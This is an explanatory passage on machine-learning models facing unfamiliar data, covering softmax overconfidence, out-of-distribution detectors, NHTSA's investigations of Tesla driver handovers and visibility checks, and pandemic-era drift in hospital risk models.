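| Training data | Test scenes | Noise | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| The whole outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.485 | 2.78 |
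| A quarter of the outdoor set | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| The whole outdoor set | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The noise figure did not rise on indoor scenes, but the other figure nearly doubled. A system that measured only noise would therefore not have detected that it was indoors.

### How a score approaches 1 far from the training data

The rescaling that turns a network's raw scores into confidence scores is called softmax. If the raw score for label k is f_k, its confidence score is

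p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

where K is the number of labels. With two labels, this depends only on the difference between the raw scores. For cats and dogs, the score for "dog" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for "cat".

A hypothetical classifier uses only an animal's weight. Its training animals weighed between 3 and 40 kg, and training produced the rule d = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 10).

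| Animal | Weight | d | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 kg | −3 | 0.047 |
| Small dog | 12 kg | 1 | 0.731 |
| Large dog | 20 kg | 5 | 0.993 |
| Horse | 500 kg | 245 | 1.000 |

The horse gets the highest score in the table, although it is the only animal unlike the training data. This is because the rule measures how far an animal is from the boundary between cats and dogs, and the horse is very far from it.

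In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of neural networks becomes nearly certain of one label when an input is scaled up far enough. These networks combine linear steps with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's raw score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. One label's raw score then pulls steadily ahead of the others, and its softmax score approaches 1.

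The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels' raw scores respond to the input in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely to break that condition. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness.

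Experiments showed that a neural network can be confident about photographs of things it was not trained to recognise. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, dogs and trucks. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs from the same collection and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which every available answer was wrong. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

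Some classifiers lose confidence far from their training data. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's confidence scores even out across the labels as the distance grows, so with two labels, an input far from every stored example would get about 0.5 for each. They knew of no comparable guarantee for ordinary neural networks.

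### How the methods produce a warning

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, each from a different random starting point. The software runs every input through all of them and averages their confidence scores. On a familiar photograph, three networks might score "dog" at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, an average of 0.96. Training did not determine how they should treat a horse, so on a photograph of one they might score "dog" at 0.98, 0.55 and 0.12. The average of 0.55 is low enough to trigger a warning.

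Ensembles miss an unfamiliar input when their members make the same mistake. If the training photographs led all three networks to associate long legs with dogs, all three may classify the horse as a dog. Flight 447's airspeed probes had a similar weakness, because all three flew through the same cloud.

Repeated dropout tests whether an input is unfamiliar by running it through a single network many times. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step of training. Engineers normally leave all the units on after training, but this method keeps switching some off at random, so the answer can vary between runs. If the answers vary widely, the input is probably unfamiliar. But every run uses parts of the same trained network, so the runs can all give the same wrong answer.

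An unfamiliar-input detector gives each input a number and raises a warning if the number crosses a threshold. Some detectors calculate this number from the classifier's own scores. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the gap between the highest raw score and the rest is generally wider for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so a narrow gap can signal unfamiliar input. Such a detector would miss the 500 kg horse because it had the widest gap of all.

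Other detectors compare a new image's features with those of the training images. Features are the list of numbers that the network's last layer before the raw scores produces for each image. The detector averages the features for each category in the training data, then measures how far the new image is from the nearest average, allowing for how much images in that category normally vary. It misses an unfamiliar object if the network never learned the features that would distinguish the object from familiar ones.

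### The 2019 comparison of methods under shift

Ovadia and colleagues compared many ways of measuring uncertainty as data moved further from the training set. They rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits, and distorted photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of severity. They also gave a text classifier newsgroup posts on topics absent from its training data. Finally, they replaced a growing share of the category codes in online advertising records with random new ones, which is roughly equivalent to the hospital coding switch.

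The methods included an ordinary network, the same network with its scores corrected after training, repeated dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. Calibration worsened with every method as the shift increased. The table gives the expected calibration error on distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. A quarter of the distorted test sets had errors at or above the upper quartile.

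| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Corrected scores | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Repeated dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles performed best under severe distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium and high levels of shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more internal units. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but still needed about five times the computation of one network.

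In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

### What newer detectors still miss

When an object belongs to no category in the training data, none of the available labels is correct. Researchers call this semantic shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a new category of object.

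Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested detectors on 14 image networks, including several recent designs. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors that relied on the classifier's scores then accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. A detector that catches fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would miss more than 60 of the 100 and flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar images. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

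Li and colleagues argue that small improvements cannot fix this, because the detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier's scores indicate which of the known labels fits best. They can be low for a familiar photograph that contains two objects, and high for an unfamiliar object that shares the features of one label. When the researchers tested only ImageNet photographs that fit more than one label, score-based detectors could barely distinguish them from unfamiliar images, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing.

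Distance-based detectors did poorly for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to detect photographs of dogs, with an AUC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

Li and colleagues estimated the best result any detector could get from a network's features by training a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC was below 0.95 on the hardest test, where a perfect score is 1. Li and colleagues call that shortfall irreducible, but they used a linear classifier on the features from one layer, so a more complex detector, or one that used other layers, might do better. Existing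 detectors scored well below even this estimate.

The researchers also argue that collecting more familiar data can make ensembles and similar methods less useful. With enough examples, separately trained versions of a network converge on the same answers, so their disagreement disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the training set grew. Kendall and Gal's earlier results are mixed on this point. Their distance-estimating network became much less uncertain about indoor scenes after training on more outdoor ones, but a network that labelled the parts of road scenes became slightly more uncertain about indoor scenes after training on more road scenes.

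Another approach is to estimate how probable each input is under the training data and flag the improbable ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x). The training data provides information about p(x) but not about p(x | unfamiliar). Li and colleagues found that one such model detected unfamiliar images better when they deliberately made it fit the familiar data less well.

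Engineers can also include examples of unfamiliar objects in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly put bottles and cans in "anything else", but did worse on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the categories it was meant to recognise. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar photographs by more than 10%.

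### Obstacles on the road

Driving software can look for unfamiliar objects by scoring every pixel in a camera image. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compared published results on two sets of road photographs, both showing obstacles outside the 19 categories in the networks' main training data. SegmentMeIfYouCan's Obstacle Track has 327 images, including some taken at night and in snow. LostAndFound has 1,043 images, taken in conditions much closer to those in the training data.

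The table gives the share of ordinary pixels that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Unlike PixOOD, RbA and UEM used examples of unfamiliar objects in training.

| Method | False alarms, Obstacle Track | False alarms, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 0.08% | 22.57% |
| UEM | 0.10% | 1.45% |
| PixOOD | 0.30% | 4.46% |
| Highest softmax score | 16.60% | 33.20% |
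| Repeated dropout | 50.31% | 35.55% |
| Ensemble | 77.20% | 82.03% |

The specialised methods were far better than the older ones on the Obstacle Track, but a method that did well there could do badly on another test. RbA would wrongly flag about 800 out of a million ordinary pixels on the Obstacle Track and about 226,000 out of a million on LostAndFound, even though the LostAndFound scenes were more like its training data.

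Among the methods Shoeb and colleagues compared, ensembles had the most false alarms on the Obstacle Track and the second most on LostAndFound, in contrast to the 2019 comparison. Averaging scores can improve calibration across many distorted photographs without picking out a small unknown object on a road. The comparison is also uneven because the methods used different underlying networks. When Shoeb and colleagues applied a simple uncertainty measure, softmax entropy, to a newer network, the false alarm rates were 4.27% and 14.86%. The older methods may therefore have performed poorly partly because of their underlying networks.

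Training on examples of unfamiliar objects cut RbA's false alarm rate on the Obstacle Track from 3.33% to 0.08%. Engineers usually take these objects from general photograph collections and paste them into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect those particular objects and still miss new ones. The Obstacle Track contains only 31 different obstacles and LostAndFound only seven types, so these tests provide limited evidence about other objects a car might meet.

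The tests are easier than real driving in other ways. They count only pixels on the road, and the Obstacle Track's scores for whole objects use a threshold chosen with the help of the correct answers. An engineer preparing a real car would have few labelled examples of unknown obstacles to help choose that threshold. RbA and some other leading methods also use networks with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical to run in real time in a car.

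Detecting unknown categories would not catch every dangerous mistake either. The obstacles at Williston and Tempe were a truck and a person with a bicycle, both ordinary things for a car to encounter. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) deals instead with predicting where vehicles will go. It evaluates a shift detector on driving data from two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and in rain, sleet and snow. With another dataset, it removes certain manoeuvres from the training data to see whether the detector flags them later. It also tests in a simulator whether the detector can warn of failures in a car's planning software while the car is moving.

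### When a warning is worth having

A detector that misses many unfamiliar objects can still be useful. A car may benefit from slowing slightly whenever its detector flags something, as long as false alarms are rare. In the 2019 comparison, ensembles cut the median calibration error on distorted photographs by about 70%, which would make any rule based on confidence more reliable. Shoeb and colleagues also suggest using detectors to collect unusual objects for later study, where a late or mistaken warning does little harm.

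The case for a detector is much weaker when it is the main protection. If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most warnings will be false, and frequent false alarms create pressure to ignore warnings or delay acting on them, as Uber did with emergency braking. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector checking ten photographs a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar objects through.

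Li and colleagues argue that it is often better to build a model that still gives the right answer despite changes such as bad weather or a different hospital scanner. Designers already try to keep a network's answers the same when the lighting or an object's position changes. The better they succeed, the less those answers can reveal that anything has changed. But making networks more robust does not help when none of the available labels is correct, and it may not be enough when the change is severe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that even models derived from CLIP, a network trained on a broad range of captioned images, perform worse when the appearance of their inputs changes.

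Even after a correct warning, the car has to choose how to respond. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detecting unknown objects should affect a car's planning. An animal can move, so the right way to avoid it may differ from the right way to avoid lost cargo, but the detector does not identify which of the two it has found.

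## Cars that hand the wheel back to the driver, 2017 to 2026

Most cars that can steer themselves rely on the driver to take over when the software reaches its limits. The driver may have only seconds to respond, whereas the copilots of Flight 447 had about four minutes to understand what had gone wrong. In one group of 16 crashes, Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether newer Tesla software fails to warn drivers when its cameras no longer have a clear view of the road.

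### Who has to watch the road

Under supervised driver assistance (SAE Level 2), the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged", as NHTSA (2022) wrote in a letter about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Because the driver is always responsible, the design does not depend on the car warning the driver before it stops helping. A warning is extra protection for a driver whose attention has wandered.

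Conditional automation (Level 3) lets the driver look away while the car drives itself under certain conditions. When those conditions end, the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, work out what is happening and act, so the system is safe only if the request comes early enough.

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may start doing so sooner if it has a severe fault. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 313 metres in 10 seconds.

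Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems, so that 10-second rule does not apply to them. Whether drivers can take over without that notice depends on how closely they are actually watching.

### Less than a second before impact

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. All happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. Where investigators had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

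In most of the crashes, a collision warning sounded just before impact. Automatic emergency braking, which is separate from Autopilot, intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged in each case. The software may have detected a situation it could not handle, or it may have switched off because the driver or the emergency braking intervened. The figure therefore does not measure how often Autopilot detected its own failure, but it does show that drivers could not rely on disengagement as a cue to act, because it usually came too late.

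A crash can still enter the official count when the system gives up control seconds before impact. Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or the vehicle was towed away, according to ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*. ClubAlfa also reports that Tesla withholds its description of the crash in 99.9% of cases as confidential business information, so outsiders usually cannot see what the software did in the final seconds.

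### Hands on the wheel are not enough

More detailed data was available for 11 of the 16 crashes. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the crash. Most had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. Nine of the cars had shown no reminder to pay attention before the final minute, and four of those had shown none since the driver last switched Autopilot on.

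NHTSA found the same pattern in a wider set of crashes. In 37 of the 43 crashes with enough data, drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before the collision. A driver can therefore pass a check for hands on the wheel without watching the road.

A driver may also touch the wheel well before doing anything useful with the car. The Uber operator in Tempe took hold of the wheel almost as soon as the alert sounded, but braked only after the impact.

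A larger review, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), estimated how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in which a Tesla hit something in its path.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
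| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of the drivers could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds before the crash. In the 135 incidents where investigators could measure the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These numbers run from the moment the hazard became visible, so they are not reaction times. Many drivers had no warning until just before impact. The sample includes only crashes and leaves out every driver who noticed the hazard in time, so it shows how supervision failed but not how often. NHTSA could not work out a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly sent data only about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes.

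In another group of 55 crashes, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel too hard or too often, and probably did not notice the handover. The cruise control kept the car moving, and it drifted out of its lane or left the road. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

Autopilot's steering design made this mistake more likely. When drivers tried to adjust the car's course, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it automatically. The agency said Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and called the company "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with software that put few limits on its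 use.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles, covering all its models with Autopilot. In its recall filing, the company accepted that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls might not be enough for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA's findings about drivers' hands and attention predate the recall, so they don't show how well the revised checks work.

### Tesla's check for poor visibility

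The 2022 investigation concerned drivers who failed to respond to hazards they could see. NHTSA is now investigating a different problem, in which the camera images become too poor for the software to drive safely and the driver may not know.

Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance systems in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced what NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when poor visibility is impairing the cameras and warn the driver. When it works, the system itself hands the problem to the driver. Its task is narrower than that of the general detectors researchers build for unfamiliar images, because it has to detect conditions such as glare, fog and dust, which are fairly common on the road.

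NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By the time it closed that stage in March 2026, it had identified nine. One of them, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in some of the crashes the check did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, and in others it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

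Failing to detect glare and alerting too late have much the same effect for a driver, because an alert immediately before impact leaves no time to act. Engineers would have to fix the two failures differently. The first requires better glare detection. The second may require a lower alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

Tesla started work on an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

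Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data, and that this eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. If that is right, the cars would need fewer warnings about glare. Fog and dust can still block the light from an object before it reaches the camera.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that often comes just before a recall. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency said its concerns applied to the check both before and after Tesla's update, and that it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number could be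 higher.

### A quieter warning

In 2024, a Tesla update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent to the company in July 2026. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

A driver looking at the road or at a phone is more likely to miss a silent message on a screen. The change matters most for drivers who are not paying attention, who also most need a warning. Tesla may have had a good reason for it, since a quieter alert might be appropriate if most alerts did not require action.

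NHTSA also asked what confidence value triggers each alert and how long each step takes, from the appearance of fog or glare to its detection, the alert and FSD switching off. With those figures, investigators could distinguish slow detection from a slow decision to warn. The agency requested counts of correct and false alarms, and details of any changes Tesla had made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Uber had faced the same trade-off between false alarms and slow responses when it delayed emergency braking.

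NHTSA also asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it said appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that Tesla considered the change unsafe.

The letter lists public statements that could lead drivers to expect too much. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement was accurate. Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to take over in fog. The drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that the conditions had impaired the software or that they needed to intervene.

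In a separate letter, NHTSA objected to a function that it said could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Those drivers would rely more on the software when they were least able to supervise it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about alert thresholds but not the one about the missing chime. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

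The same article reported that a Tesla had driven through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far links the crash to poor visibility.

The release notes for Tesla's FSD version 15, which began reaching cars in November, describe driver monitoring that works better with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving modes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

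### Whether a late handover is worse than none

A handover warns the driver, but it also takes control away from the software, which is an argument against handing over when only a second is left. The driver may be startled and not know what is wrong, as happened to the pilots of Flight 447, and might, for example, swerve into another lane when the software would have kept the car straight.

The crash data offer limited support for this. The 55 accidental overrides show that a car can leave its lane within seconds of losing automated steering. In most of those crashes, the driver would probably have been safer if the steering had stayed on. But in the crashes where a Tesla hit something ahead, the most common driver error was doing nothing until it was too late. A last-second handover probably made little difference to those drivers.

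The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the car keeps braking during the handover. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph towards a stationary truck sounds an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. Either the driver or the car can slow it at 7 metres per second squared. The table uses these invented figures to compare the speed at impact if only the driver brakes and if the car brakes as soon as it sounds the alert.

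| Time to impact at the alert | Only the driver brakes | The car brakes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70 mph | 52 mph |
| 2 seconds | 62 mph | 23 mph |
| 3 seconds | 40 mph | Stops in time |
| 4 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

One second before impact, an alert alone achieves nothing, while braking removes about 45% of the car's kinetic energy. A late handover is therefore worse than none if it disables automatic braking that would have worked. If automatic braking stays enabled, the alert does little harm and may get the driver to help.

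In about half of the 16 crashes that NHTSA reviewed in 2022, emergency braking intervened even though Autopilot was giving up control, so the two functions can work separately. The agency did not report how much the braking slowed the cars. The review also cannot establish how often emergency braking works, because it did not include cars that stopped in time.

Emergency braking is a weaker safeguard in fog or glare because it can respond only to an obstacle that the car has detected. In several of the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Emergency braking that used the same cameras might well have missed it too.

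But a car can detect poor visibility without detecting an obstacle, so it could start slowing when its view deteriorates, without waiting for the driver to respond. In the example above, the car needs about 70 metres to stop from 70 mph, but only 17 metres from 35 mph. False alarms would still slow the car unnecessarily, but slowing gradually would carry less risk of a rear-end collision than an emergency stop.

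In September 2026 Tesla introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which lets FSD take control from the driver if a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it (Teslarati, *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion*, 2026). It can also take over when the driver seems inattentive or appears to have switched FSD off by accident, which was the problem in the 55 override crashes.

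The only evidence so far that it works is Tesla's own description and an owner's video of a car avoiding a curb. The frontal-collision function works only on highways, below 85 mph, when the road is not slippery and the software detects no pedestrians or cyclists, so it depends on the same perception that fails in poor visibility. Pressing the brake lightly does not cancel the manoeuvre, and a driver who wants to override it must turn the wheel firmly. Once the danger has passed, the car chimes and returns control to the driver, even if it intervened because that driver seemed inattentive.

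## Models during the pandemic, 2020 to 2023

The coronavirus pandemic changed hospitals, shops, banks and the housing market within weeks, so many models met new conditions almost everywhere at once, whereas fog affects only the cars driving through it. Few of these models had a person ready to take over, as a driver can in a car. People discovered the problems through complaints, accuracy figures, financial results and, in some cases, research published years later.

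### Familiar inputs with different outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a grocery model gives a 95% chance that a certain shop will have toilet paper in stock. Customers then start hoarding it, and the true chance falls to 50%. This is concept shift, as in the earlier soft-drink example. The next order is for the same product from the same shop as thousands of earlier orders, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

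One failed search would prove little, since the model's 95% figure implies that about one in 20 will fail. But if 10 out of 20 searches failed, the model would almost certainly be wrong. If the 95% figure were right and the searches were independent, the odds against so many failures would be more than ten million to one.

The mix of cases in hospitals also changed. A very ill patient in April 2020 might have resembled patients the model had already processed, but there were suddenly many more such patients. Counting the model's outputs can reveal such a change before anyone knows the outcomes, but not whether the outputs are wrong.

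### The surge in sepsis alerts

Early in the pandemic, nurses at the University of Michigan noticed that the Epic Sepsis Model was generating more alerts. The number felt "untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Researchers reported in 2021 that the model had performed poorly there even on patients from before the pandemic.

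Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the alert counts matched the nurses' reports. They used scores recorded at four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6 out of 100, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

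| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The total number of daily alerts barely changed at first because hospitals were emptying. The share of patients with an alert started to rise a week before the total did, so a drift monitor that tracked the share could have detected the change sooner than one that tracked the total.

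The surge in alerts does not prove that the model had become less accurate, because a model that correctly estimates the risk of sepsis should produce more alerts when patients are sicker. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients and left those who remained sicker on average. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

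The cancellations alone cannot explain the figures. Even if none of the departing patients had triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be 14%, below the 21% observed. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from a change in how the model scored them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

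Even correct alerts could have caused problems, because many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and that response may not have suited patients with a virus. Nurses also had limited time to respond. Pausing the alerts was therefore reasonable even without proof that the model was wrong, although it removed any correct warnings that staff would have acted on.

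### A cancer model that missed more patients

Staff are more likely to notice when a model produces too many alerts than when it produces too few. Conversation Connect, a model at a large academic cancer centre, estimates the risk that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days. Since January 2019 it has prompted doctors to consider discussing future care with patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%.

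In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the algorithm's predictions for 237,336 appointments. Before the pandemic, it flagged 59.0% of appointments with patients who died within the next 180 days. This share, its sensitivity, fell to 42.5% between June and December 2020. The patients' ages, numbers of other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in both periods.

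The proposed cause was missing information. The model used 159 items from the previous six months of a patient's record, including laboratory results. When in-person appointments fell, the share of appointments without a preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average estimated risk was 1.5% for appointments without a test and 14.0% for those with one.

Before the pandemic, the lack of a recent test may have been a sign that a patient was doing well, but during the pandemic it could also mean that the patient was avoiding the hospital. The earlier heart-failure example had a similar fault, because a gap in the record looked like good news.

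Missing tests probably explain only part of the decline. The share of appointments flagged as high-risk fell by 6.5 percentage points, from 34.7% to 28.2%. If the model flagged only patients with tests, it flagged about 42% of them before the pandemic. Removing the tests from another 6.4% of appointments would reduce the flagged share by only about 2.7 points, assuming those patients were typical. The rest of the decline may have occurred because patients who still had tests had fewer results, or because those without tests were sicker than average.

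The peer-reviewed version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), made a weaker claim about the cause, stating that fewer laboratory tests "may have contributed". It also found that calibration and the model's overall ability to distinguish patients did not decline markedly. Those measures average over all patients, whereas sensitivity depends on which patients score above the threshold. If a patient's estimate falls from 11% to 9%, her doctor no longer gets a prompt, but the averages barely change.

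Researchers documented the decline in a preprint published in March 2022, more than a year after the period it described. Nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity until 180 days after an appointment, but the hospital could have counted high-risk patients and missing tests every week.

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* found a briefer change in another cancer-mortality model, whose AUC across all patients fell in late spring 2020 and rose again that summer. Among patients with metastatic solid tumours, the model's performance fluctuated with no clear pattern.

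### When the number of alerts cannot change

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Staff treat roughly the top 10% as high-risk, so the number flagged stays almost constant however much the population changes. Counting flagged patients would therefore not have revealed such a change.

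*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recalculated past scores and compared them with what happened to the veterans. The table's 2018 precision and its shares of cases flagged in 2016 and 2018 are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Date of score | Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | Flagged veterans who were among them | Share of all such cases flagged |
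|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

By the end, the score's flags were less likely to be correct, and Kolla and colleagues estimated that this meant 18,288 more false alarms than in 2016. The score still identified about half of the veterans who were later hospitalised or died. Its precision fell mainly because those outcomes had become rarer, as in the earlier flu example.

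Most of the fall in precision came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The researchers measured outcomes for the 2019 scores in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just begun to disrupt American hospitals, so the timing only partly supports the study's link between the drift and the pandemic.

Retraining on pandemic data is also risky because some of the changes were temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, which studied models that predict deaths around surgery, found fewer elective operations and sicker patients in the first wave. After the second wave, the figures had almost returned to normal. A model fitted closely to data from the spring of 2020 could have been wrong again within months.

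### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart delivers groceries that its workers collect from ordinary stores. It cannot see the shelves, so a model estimates the chance that each item is in stock. If the chance is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. This resembles a system that refers uncertain cases to a person, but it works only if the estimate falls when the shelves empty.

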